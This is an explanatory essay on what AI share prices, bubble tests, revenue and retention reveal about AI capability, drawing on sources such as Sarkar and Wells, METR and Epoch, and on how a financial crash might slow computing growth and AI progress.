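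A long delay alone could explain most of the losses. At a discount rate of 15 percent, a company whose profits arrive 15 years later than expected is worth 88 percent less, which is how far Aurora's shares had fallen. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, and the Nasdaq lost about a third of its value, so some of the fall had nothing to do with self-driving cars. Waymo's service was better evidence about the technology, because it had been carrying members of the public around the suburbs of Phoenix with nobody at the wheel since October 2020. The service was small and the area was sunny with wide roads, so it was fair to doubt whether it would spread, but it showed that the cars could drive themselves there.

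Waymo also shows a weakness in using share prices to follow a technology. It was part of Alphabet, which makes most of its money from advertising, so Waymo's progress was barely visible in Alphabet's share price. Most of the publicly traded self-driving companies had achieved less, and an index of their shares in 2022 would have left out Waymo, the leader in the field.

Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026). In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Anyone who concluded in 2022 that self-driving cars would not work was wrong, at least about the cities where Waymo operates.

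The doubts that Goldfarb mentioned in 2019 had some basis, though. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch that was closed for construction and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. A closed freeway is the kind of unusual situation that Waymo's chief executive had worried about eight years earlier. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country for the second time that year. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, November 2026) reports that the company had also issued two safety recalls by the end of the month, one for a problem it could not yet fix.

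## What do AI share prices and revenues say about AI capability?

Shares in self-driving car companies collapsed in 2022 even though Waymo's cars were already carrying passengers. But most of those companies were small, and few people followed them closely. The main AI shares belong to some of the largest companies in the world, and thousands of analysts study them, so we might expect their prices to be more informative. Economists have developed statistical tests that look for bubbles in these prices.

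### What a bubble test detects

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, applied such a test to the daily share prices of 12 large technology and chip companies. In simplified form, the test fits this equation to each company's prices:

x_t = μ + δx_{t−1} + u_t

Here x_t is the price on day t, μ is a constant, and u_t is the effect of that day's unpredictable news. If δ is 1, the share's average daily gain in dollars is the same whether it costs $10 or $1,000. If δ is above 1, the average gain grows with the price, which statisticians call explosive growth. With δ at 1.003 and μ at zero, a price would double in about 230 trading days without any news.

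To find when a bubble began, Sarkar and Wells estimate δ from the early part of a share's price history, then re-estimate it as they add each day. They date the start of a bubble to when a statistic based on δ rises above a threshold and stays there for two months. To set the threshold, they simulate prices without explosive growth and choose a level that about a tenth of the simulations exceed. About one false alarm among 12 companies would therefore not be surprising.

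An older version of the test assumes constant volatility, so it can mistake a volatile period for explosive growth. It found explosive growth in 11 of the 12 companies between 2022 and 2026, but also in 10 of the 11 it could test between 2018 and 2020, which Sarkar and Wells find implausible. Their version, which allows volatility to change, found explosive growth in six companies between 2022 and 2026: Nvidia, Alphabet, Broadcom, Palantir, the chip manufacturer TSMC and the memory maker Micron. It found no bubble in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2026, but found one between April 1995 and September 2000.

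The evidence is uncertain even for those six companies. Sarkar and Wells calculated a 95 percent confidence interval for each company's δ, and only Micron's was entirely above 1.

The word "collapse" can mislead too, because in this test it means only that explosive growth has stopped. Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's bubble from November 2023 to September 2024, but the shares reached $147 in November 2024, two months after the supposed collapse. They were worth $152.55 at the end of November 2026, after losing a quarter of their value in a month, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (Ehsan, 2026).

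A more basic limitation is that the test uses only prices, so it cannot distinguish a mania from a run of excellent profits, let alone measure how good a company's AI is. Wang and Chen point out that prices can grow explosively because profits are doing the same. Sarkar and Wells themselves link the start of Nvidia's bubble to surprisingly good earnings, and Micron's to a shortage of the memory chips that AI needs. Wang and Chen recommend also testing ratios such as price to sales. If a company's share price and sales both double every year, the price looks explosive but the ratio stays flat.

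*Examining the Relationship between Scientific Publishing Activity and Hype-Driven Financial Bubbles* (Chelikavada and Bennett, 2025) looked for patterns in how scientists cited one another during the dot-com boom. It then checked whether the same patterns could predict an AI bubble and found that they could not. In any case, citations show which ideas researchers are using and don't measure how well an AI system performs.

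### A diagnosis by layer

In May 2026, Wang and Chen reviewed existing evidence to assess what supports prices in each layer of the AI industry. They made no new estimates.

| Layer | What supports its prices | What could make them too high |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large sales, high margins, scarce supply | The shortage ends, or customers have ordered more than they need |
| Cloud companies | Established business customers | New data centers earn poor returns |
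| Model developers | Rapid adoption | High running costs, and rivals with similar models |
| Applications | Software that becomes part of customers' daily work | Customers can easily switch |
| Agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) | The possibility of automating whole processes | Mistakes, security failures and legal liability |

They found the clearest signs of a bubble among private model developers with very high valuations, application companies with thin profits, and speculative data center projects. The leading chip and cloud companies had much more revenue to support their share prices.

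Most of the risks in the last column concern competition and costs, and only the last row is directly about whether AI can do the job. Wang and Chen suggest checking how often agents complete their tasks, but they do not measure this, and capability is not among the five kinds of evidence in their proposed method. They do argue from capability to price when they cite experiments in which AI made workers more productive as a reason to doubt that the whole boom is a bubble.

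### DeepSeek and Nvidia, January 2025

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia lost $589 billion of its market value, more than any company had ever lost in one day. Its shares fell 16.86 percent, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025). The reported cause was a chatbot from the Chinese start-up DeepSeek that had apparently matched the leading American systems for a fraction of the investment (NDTV, *Nvidia Loses Nearly $600 Billion As China's DeepSeek Jolts Tech Shares*, 2025). Shares in Nvidia's competitors and suppliers also fell, and Fortune (2025) reported that Broadcom was down more than 19 percent.

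Nvidia's shares fell because investors had learned that capable AI was cheaper to build than they had thought, and they worried that developers would buy fewer chips. If anything, this news suggested that AI was stronger than people had believed, so it would be a mistake to infer from the fall that AI was weaker.

The investors may have been wrong about chips as well. If the cost of answering a question falls by 90 percent and people ask ten times as many questions, developers spend as much on computing as before. Worldwide chip sales in September 2026 were 146.8 percent higher than a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *September Chip Sales Rise 146.8% Before Chip Index Falls 12.25%* (2026).

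### Claude and software shares, February 2026

A year later, investors sold software shares because they feared that AI was too capable. On Friday, January 30, 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted its workplace assistant, Claude Cowork, to fields such as law, finance and marketing. The following Tuesday, shares in the data company Thomson Reuters and the legal services company LegalZoom each fell by more than 15 percent (Zahn, 2026, *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*). *Anthropic's Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff* (Nolan, 2026) attributed the selloff to panic that tools like Claude would make traditional business software obsolete. Two days later Anthropic released a model that could do financial analysis, and shares in financial services companies fell too (Semafor, 2026, *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work*).

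Information Age reported that the main index of American software shares fell by about 8 percent in a week and had lost about $1 trillion since January 28. The plug-ins came out two days after that date, so they cannot have caused the whole decline.

These falls do not prove that Claude could replace the software, either. Few of the sellers could have tested the plug-ins on a law firm's actual work within two trading days, and investors can overreact out of fear as easily as out of enthusiasm. Later that month, a research firm's fictional account of an AI-caused economic crisis in 2028 helped to push American shares down again, although it included no tests of what AI could do.

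The episode also makes broad technology indexes hard to interpret. The Nasdaq includes both companies that sell AI and companies that AI might replace, so it can fall because investors think AI is disappointing or because they think it is very capable.

### Chip shares and mathematics, autumn 2026

The fall in AI shares in late 2026 was much longer, and it coincided with some of AI's most impressive results.

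| Date (2026) | Chip shares (PHLX Semiconductor Index) | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | | OpenAI's AI refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis |
| October 30 | Down 15.4 percent for the month | |
| November 5 | Down 12.25 percent in one day | |
| November 20 | | A mathematician working with Claude announces a proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| November 30 | Down 11.7 percent for the month, and 25.3 percent since the end of September | |
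| December 4 | Down 6.4 percent in one day | |

*Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the index had risen so much earlier in the year that it was still 33 percent higher at the end of November than in January.

The October losses mainly followed disappointing company results. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reported that Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent in a day when growth in its search advertising slowed, partly because people were using Google's AI mode. Intel's fell 29 percent after it forecast a long slowdown in personal computer sales because the AI boom had made memory chips so expensive. The popularity of AI had hurt both companies. In the same week, Anthropic published figures showing that its revenue was rising fast.

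The main reported cause of the November selloff in tech shares was an election. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that voters had backed candidates and ballot measures that would restrict new data centers, and that investors concluded technology companies would build fewer of them. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) also cites higher interest rates and doubts about whether AI spending would pay off. One fund manager told Reuters that there was "no question" that AI would transform the world, but that this did not make every AI share worth its price.

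Reporters infer these causes from the timing and from what investors tell them, which is an imprecise method. EconoTimes warns that the chip index falling two days after excellent sales figures does not establish a connection. Doubts about whether spending will pay off could also include doubts about what AI can do. Some people who sold in November may well have thought that AI was less capable than they had hoped.

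If investors thought AI had stopped improving, they were wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which much of computer science relied on, said roughly that any method for solving a certain kind of logic puzzle must take exponentially longer as the puzzle grows. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) explains that the refutation came with a computer-checked proof. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. According to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026), Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published the proof as 17 million lines of code, and the next day independent mathematicians used several programs to confirm that every step was valid.

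These results do not show that investors were wrong about AI companies' profits, because few customers will pay for a theorem about prime numbers. But people could check whether the proofs were correct without waiting for share prices to recover.

### How markets react to new models

In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang estimated how much of each American company's work a system like ChatGPT could do or assist with. In the weeks after ChatGPT came out, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by about 0.4 percent a day. Investors apparently expected AI to save these companies money, whereas in February 2026 they expected it to take customers from software companies. A more capable model can therefore raise or lower a company's share price, depending on whether the company is more likely to use AI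 or to compete with it.

Bond prices depend on the whole economy, so they might seem to avoid this problem. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that if investors expected AI to transform the world soon, interest rates would be high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save, and so do people who expect AI to have killed them by then. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher rates. Rates were low at the time, so the paper concluded that investors did not expect such a transformation soon.

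Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi used this idea in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They found that long-term US interest rates typically fell around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024 and stayed lower for weeks. According to their economic model, investors either expected slower growth than before or gave less weight to extreme outcomes, such as extinction or a world of plenty. Yet the AI models released in those years were much better than their predecessors.

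This may have happened because investors had expected even better models, or the theory that links interest rates to AI may be wrong. This is the joint-hypothesis problem again, since any reading of the price depends on a theory of what the price should have been. Long-term rates then rose by about a percentage point in 2026, which might mean that investors had come to expect more from AI, or only that governments and companies were borrowing more.

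Even if we could interpret market prices perfectly, we would learn only what investors believe about AI. Investors get most of their information from the same tests and demonstrations as everyone else.

### Does the same hype inflate prices and claims?

A more careful sceptic could argue that excitement about a technology leads investors to overpay and companies to exaggerate, without claiming that high prices themselves show AI to be weak. Companies also have more to gain from exaggerating when money is easy to raise. If we learn that AI shares are in a bubble, we should therefore suspect that claims about AI capability are inflated too.

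This is a good argument, but it applies only to claims that hype can affect. Suppose that 80 percent of companies' claims about their AI systems are true in ordinary times, and only 50 percent during a boom. Suppose also that an independent test confirms 95 percent of true claims and 5 percent of false ones.

| | Ordinary times | Boom |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the claim is true, before the test | 80% | 50% |
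| Chance that it is true, after the system passes | 99% | 95% |

Before the test, learning that there is a boom should make us much less confident in the company's claim, but it hardly matters once we have the result. The result depends on what the system can do, and a high share price does not improve the system's performance on the test.

Hype can affect tests too. Developers may train their models on the test questions or publish only their best results, and test makers may depend on AI companies for funding. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark. The research group Epoch AI had created the benchmark, but OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems. Many of the mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this. The public version of o3 scored about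 10 percent when Epoch tested it in April 2025.

The two figures are not strictly comparable, because OpenAI may have used a different version of o3 and given it more computing power. Still, anyone who had lowered OpenAI's figure would have been closer to the performance customers got, though it took a second, independent test to show by how much to lower it.

Some results can be checked in a way that hype barely affects. A proof-checking program, for example, accepts a proof of the Riemann hypothesis only if each step follows from the ones before it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that independent mathematicians ran several such programs on Alpöge's code, and that the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative, which specialize in this kind of checking, endorsed the result.

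### Companies that faked AI

Some companies have gone beyond exaggeration. Nate, an American start-up, had a shopping app that was supposed to buy products from any online store with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases. In April 2025, federal prosecutors in New York charged him with fraud. They alleged that the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a call center in the Philippines completed the orders by hand.

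The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, has brought similar civil cases. In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, whose system took orders at fast-food drive-throughs. Presto had claimed the system removed the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in for most orders. In March 2024 the commission fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a total of $400,000 for claiming to use AI in ways they did not.

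If the allegations against Saniger are true, investors paid too much for Nate because they believed a false claim about what its technology could do. Someone who inferred from the inflated price that the technology didn't work as claimed would then have been right about Nate's software, but not about AI in general. By the time prosecutors charged Saniger, OpenAI had released an agent that could fill a shopping basket on an ordinary website, although the user still had to enter the payment details.

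### Revenue and renewals

Revenue is better evidence of capability than share prices. An investor can profit from shares in a company whose product is useless by selling them to someone more optimistic, but a business that buys a useless AI service usually cannot resell it. Customers also learn how well the product works by using it, and can stop paying if it disappoints them.

For this reason, customers who stay are more informative than customers who sign up. Analysts often measure this with net revenue retention:

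net revenue retention = this year's revenue from last year's customers / last year's revenue from the same customers

Suppose two companies each had 100 customers last year who paid $1,000 each. At the first, 95 stay and spend an average of $1,400, so its revenue grows by 33 percent and its retention is 133 percent. At the second, only 40 stay, but 150 new customers sign up at the old price, so its revenue grows by 90 percent while its retention is 40 percent. The second company is growing much faster, even though most of last year's customers have left.

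OpenRouter is a service that gives programmers access to many AI models. *State of AI* (2025), its report with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that most users of a new model soon stopped using it. But about 40 percent of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro around their release were still using them five months later. The report suggests that people stay with the first model that can do a job they need done. Those who left may have found a better model, so low retention for one model does not mean that AI as a whole is disappointing its users.

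Revenue and retention can both still mislead. Nate's customers received their goods, so they had a reason to keep using the app, and no one could have told from its retention figures whether people or software were entering the orders. Its costs might have been a clue, because paying a person to complete each purchase is expensive. Wang and Chen therefore recommend looking at AI developers' revenue minus their computing costs. Even that mainly measures the health of the business, since a developer can lose money even when its AI gives excellent answers.

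The buyer may also not be the user. An executive worried about falling behind can buy AI software for 10,000 employees, and the contract may run for a year or more after most of them have stopped using it. Some revenue comes from companies that the seller finances. If a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends the money on chips, the chipmaker's sales rise by $10 billion before any user has paid. Customers who fear a shortage may order more chips than they need, then cut back once supply improves.

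Chip sales are an especially indirect measure of what AI can do. They mostly reflect how much computing cloud companies expect to sell later. Because they are measured in dollars, they also rise when buyers pay more for the same chips, so part of the 146.8 percent increase to September 2026 must have come from the rise in memory prices that hurt Intel.

Revenue can also understate capability. Many people use AI for free, and competition can push prices down while the models get better. If a developer cuts its price by 90 percent and its customers use its models for five times as much work, its revenue halves.

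### Measuring capability directly

Giving AI systems tasks and seeing how many they complete is a simpler way to measure capability than inferring it from prices. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to AI. Models usually do well on tasks that take people a few minutes and worse on longer ones. METR fits a curve to the results to find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. It calls this length the model's time horizon.

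In March 2025, METR reported that the best model had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, the time horizon would have reached a little under three hours by February 2026. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had a time horizon of more than ten hours.

The margin of error on that estimate ran from about six hours to several days, because METR had few tasks difficult enough for the model to fail. The same tasks would measure a stronger model even less precisely. A ten-hour time horizon also means only that a model succeeds at half of the ten-hour tasks, and its horizon for 80 percent success is much shorter. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and success criteria, unlike a lot of office work.

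Epoch's main measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many benchmarks. It jointly estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model, which allows comparisons between models tested on different benchmarks. This is useful because benchmarks quickly become too easy for new models. In late 2025, Epoch found that the best score on the index had risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as it had before.

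But an index is limited by its benchmarks, which can miss large differences between models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 percent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index.

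Epoch also reports that, on research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They preferred their own work to better work by people. They did best at analyzing a data center, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

One organization's tasks are a small sample, and Epoch's staff were judging work that might one day replace their own. But a sceptic could use these results, rather than share prices, to argue that AI cannot yet do a researcher's job. An optimist might reply that 82 percent of a demanding standard is already very good and that models are improving quickly. Epoch could help settle the argument by giving the same tasks to the next models.

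## Would a financial crash slow AI progress?

A fall in AI shares is poor evidence about what today's systems can do, but it could slow the development of better ones. Developers improve AI partly by using more computing power, and investors and lenders provide a growing share of the money to pay for it.

When a company's share price halves, it has to sell twice as many shares to raise the same amount. Lenders also tend to charge more, because the company is worth less relative to its debts. The company then orders fewer chips and data centers. A year or two later, its researchers have less computing power than they had planned for, so they train smaller models and run fewer experiments on how to build better ones.

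Two things can weaken a crash's effect on AI progress. If chips are scarce and one company cancels its order, the next customer simply gets chips sooner. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late with new capacity, not because it was short of money. Spending also responds slowly, as it did after British railway shares peaked in 1845, because companies and investors have already committed much of it. As of September 2026, Alphabet had committed to $924 billion of future purchases.

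A falling share price can also change the plans of a company that doesn't need investors' money. Meta's shares lost about three-quarters of their value between September 2021 and November 2022, when investors objected to its spending. Meta cut its capital expenditure from about $32 billion in 2022 to $28 billion in 2023, though it still released a much better language model that year.

### Spending and borrowing in 2026

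The four largest spenders expect their 2026 capital expenditure to total $720 to $740 billion. In the third quarter, three of them spent more than their businesses brought in.

| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow, July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
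| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

The spending plans are from Fitzgerald, and the cash flows are from 王 (2026), in *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. The four companies together still had $62 billion of free cash flow over the year to September, down from $209 billion a year earlier.

A company with negative free cash flow can still fund most of its investment from its own business. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the quarter and was $9.1 billion short, so its business covered about 82 percent of the spending. Meta's covered about 94 percent, and Meta also has more than $82 billion in cash and securities (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*). If nobody had lent to these two companies, they could have kept building at nearly the same rate for some time. Amazon would have had to cut much more deeply or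 draw on its savings.

However, borrowing is growing quickly. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that the big cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments, such as leases and guarantees, exceed $4 trillion.

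On November 26, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that AI financing was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble more likely to spread. The Bank thinks these commitments could come under strain if investors expect less revenue from AI. It also says that markets outside technology shares had coped well with the recent selloff. The Bank suspects that AI investment is helping to raise interest rates around the world. If so, a slump in that investment could make borrowing somewhat cheaper for companies still building.

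### Which developers need outside money?

OpenAI is the leading developer most exposed to a crash. It expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in during 2026, about 80 percent above its earlier forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expects a further $40 billion shortfall in 2027, even if revenue triples to about $105 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI was still trying to complete a $20 billion funding round in December and had given investors more time. OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing is expensive.

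Anthropic is in a stronger position, but it has committed to very large purchases of computing. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026. Anthropic spent only $482 million on equipment because it mostly rents its computing. It has contracts for $630 billion of future computing and cannot cancel 70 percent of that, or $441 billion. It had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it went public in November, and the offering raised another $79 billion before fees, based on the share count and price in its announcement (Anthropic, 2026). That would cover years of losses like last quarter's $567 million, but Anthropic needs much more revenue or outside money to pay for its contracts.

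Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratories can draw on advertising profits. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, raised $85.7 billion in its June share sale, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026).

Profits offer less protection than they seem to, because the companies are one another's customers. Microsoft and Amazon rent computing to Anthropic, for example, so part of their cloud revenue depends on whether investors keep backing AI developers. But the failure of one developer would not remove its chips or staff from the industry. If OpenAI ran out of money, its competitors could hire its researchers and rent the data centers it had reserved.

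### How much would computing slow?

The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on November 5, 2026. Suppose each dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing power as it did the year before. Spending must then be growing about 1.8-fold a year, since 1.8 × 1.4 ≈ 2.5. With 2.5-fold growth, the computing power sold each year rises tenfold in 2.5 years. If spending stopped growing, the computing power sold would grow only 1.4-fold a year, and the same increase would take 6.8 years.

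Developers would also keep the chips they already had, so total computing power would grow faster than sales. The table continues the example and assumes no chips wear out.

| Spending on chips | Total computing after 1 year | After 3 years | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps growing 1.8-fold a year | 2.5 times | 15.6 times | 2.5 years |
| Freezes | 1.8 times | 4.7 times | 5 years |
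| Halves, then freezes | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 6.7 years |
| Stops completely | No change | No change | Never |

Even if spending halved, developers would have nearly three times as much computing power after three years, but less than a fifth of what they would have had if the boom had continued.

But the boom might not have continued even without a crash. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs model in which AI capital expenditure rises from about $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or 16 percent a year. With the same improvement in chips, sales of computing power would grow only 1.6-fold a year and take almost five years to rise tenfold. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* also predicts a slowdown, because when a single increase in computing power costs hundreds of billions of dollars, investors will wait to see what one project earns before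 paying for the next. Spending has so far exceeded such forecasts, and Fitzgerald thinks the four largest companies alone are likely to spend $1 trillion in 2027.

The leading developers could avoid part of a slowdown by using a larger share of the world's chips. They currently use a minority, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and their computing has been growing faster than the world total. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. The developers can't outpace the total for long, because once they use most of the chips, their computing can grow only as fast as the supply.

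### How long do the chips last?

AI chips age much faster than railway track or fiber-optic cable, which can last for decades. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists warns that chips and data centers may suddenly become stranded assets that no longer earn back their cost. Invezz's *The AI bubble may burst, but it won't be as bad* (2025) predicts instead that owners of idle data centers would slash their prices, giving the surviving developers cheap computing.

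A crash could lose money for a chip's owner while giving researchers more computing time. Jaffe and Sherburn, two researchers who tested AI models in 2026, valued an hour on one of Nvidia's H100 chips at $2.50. Including its share of the server and the cooling, an H100 draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, which costs about 11 cents an hour at a typical industrial price. If a crash cut the rent to 50 cents an hour, the owner might never recover the purchase price but would still do better to rent the chip out than to switch it off, because the rent would exceed the cost of electricity. A researcher with a fixed budget could then rent five times as many hours.

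That $2.50 is also evidence that chips stay useful for a fairly long time, because Nvidia began selling the H100 in 2022. Google told investors that its servers and networking equipment generally have useful lives of six years. In November 2025 the chief executive of CoreWeave, a company that rents out chips, said its A100s, a 2020 design, were fully booked. He had an interest in saying so, because CoreWeave spreads the cost of its chips over six years, and a shorter period would reduce its reported profit.

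Other evidence suggests that chips have shorter useful lives. The investor Michael Burry, who was betting against AI shares, argued in 2025 that chips last only two or three years and that the cloud companies were exaggerating their profits by assuming longer lives. In January 2025 Amazon shortened its estimate for some servers from six years to five because AI was developing so quickly, while Meta lengthened its estimate to five and a half years. In December 2026 The Information reported unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates.

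Chips can also break. When Meta trained a large model on 16,384 H100 chips in 2024, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. That rate is equivalent to about 9 percent of the chips failing each year, though technicians can repair some of these faults.

A crash would at least leave behind fairly new chips. If sales have been growing 2.5-fold a year, 60 percent of all the computing power sold is less than a year old, and 84 percent is less than two. Even by Burry's estimate of how long chips last, much of it would have a year or two left, and by Google's at least four. Google expects its buildings, which made up about 35 percent of its technical investment in the third quarter, to last longer, between seven and 40 years.

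Trained models do not wear out. Doctorow's prediction that owners would switch off the largest ones seems unlikely to come true for those with paying customers. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $11.6 billion and spent $5.6 billion on computing. Even if such a company went bankrupt, a buyer would have good reason to keep its models running.

### Better methods

Developers also learn to get the same performance from less computing, which is called algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates that better methods have the same effect as multiplying computing by about 3.5 each year. Epoch estimates that computing in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year. Together, these are equivalent to about 17.5 times as much computing each year. Fivefold growth is 2.3 doublings and 3.5-fold growth is 1.8,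 so a little over half of the progress, measured in doublings, comes from more computing.

A crash could affect more than half of AI progress, because researchers find better methods by running experiments, and those need chips too. A reader of a newsletter by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued for this reason that a crash would slow AI much more than the dot-com crash slowed the internet. Investment has been bringing both chips and people into AI, and a crash would interrupt both. The dot-coms also built fairly little, as an interviewee points out in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, although telecommunications companies built a great deal.

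Telecomlive's *A bursting bubble would be great for AI*, a reposted opinion piece, argues that scarcity would force companies to do more with fewer chips. DeepSeek's low costs are some evidence for this, but DeepSeek could learn from what richer companies had already tried. Scarcity gives researchers a stronger motive to find efficient methods, but it also leaves them fewer chips for testing their ideas.

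Efficiency can also improve quickly during a boom. Epoch estimates that the amount of work AI agents could do on the world's chips grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the chips' computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much work as a year earlier.

### A forecast with less computing

Whitfill and his colleagues have published the most explicit forecast of how AI would progress if computing grew more slowly. They forecast METR's time horizon with this rule:

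future growth of time horizon = (past growth of time horizon / past growth of computing) × future growth of computing

Growth here means the rate of doubling, so if computing takes twice as long to double, the time horizon does too. OpenAI's research computing and its models' time horizons had both been doubling about every seven months. If OpenAI's budget froze and the computing it could buy grew only 1.4-fold a year, both would double about every 25 months. After three years, a ten-hour time horizon would then reach about 27 hours instead of about 350.

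That applies their rule to a slump. Their own scenario uses OpenAI's 2025 spending plans, under which the company's computing grows at close to the old rate until about 2028 and then more slowly. Models would then complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029, and reaching 80 percent reliability on those tasks would be delayed by seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

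OpenAI has since raised its plans, so those dates are outdated. It told investors in February 2026 that it planned to spend about $600 billion on computing, and in July it raised the figure to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026).

One of the rule's two main assumptions is that the link between computing and time horizon stays the same as models grow. To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. In each family, the models use much the same methods. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with computing but levelled off slightly at the highest amounts, and the researchers do not consider the result decisive.

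The other assumption is that computing, not researchers' effort, limits the discovery of better methods. This rules out AI systems speeding up research on a fixed number of chips. The assumption may already be too pessimistic, since time horizons were well above the seven-month trend by February 2026, and growth in computing probably had not sped up as much.

### AI that does AI research

The best test of that assumption so far is *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of how well AI models choose experiments. *TasteVal* gave 20 models eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data for training a language model. Each model planned experiments and interpreted the results, but the same separate AI agent always wrote the code, which separated the model's judgment from its programming ability. Each attempt could use one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours.

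Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts and took the best attempt on each problem as the standard. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, needing about 43 percent of the computing time to reach the same score. That estimate has a wide margin of error, from 1.15 to 4.37 times. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. If developers could keep that up during a slump, they would gain far more from better experiments than they lost from buying fewer chips. But the quality of the models' final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has doubled only every 14.6 months and shows no sign of speeding up. So the recent models mostly reach a good result sooner, which is less impressive than achieving results nobody could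 before.

The 2.3-fold gain means finishing sooner on the same chip, so a developer that lost half its chips would not necessarily get the same benefit. The problems also came with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half. The sample was too small to be sure of the size of the drop, and the human experts had not worked under the same restriction.

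Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model classify 540 of the models' final submissions, and it found no component that was new to the research literature. Most of the better submissions combined known methods. The human experts' submissions contained nothing new either, so the result may reflect the limits of 40-hour problems more than the limits of AI.

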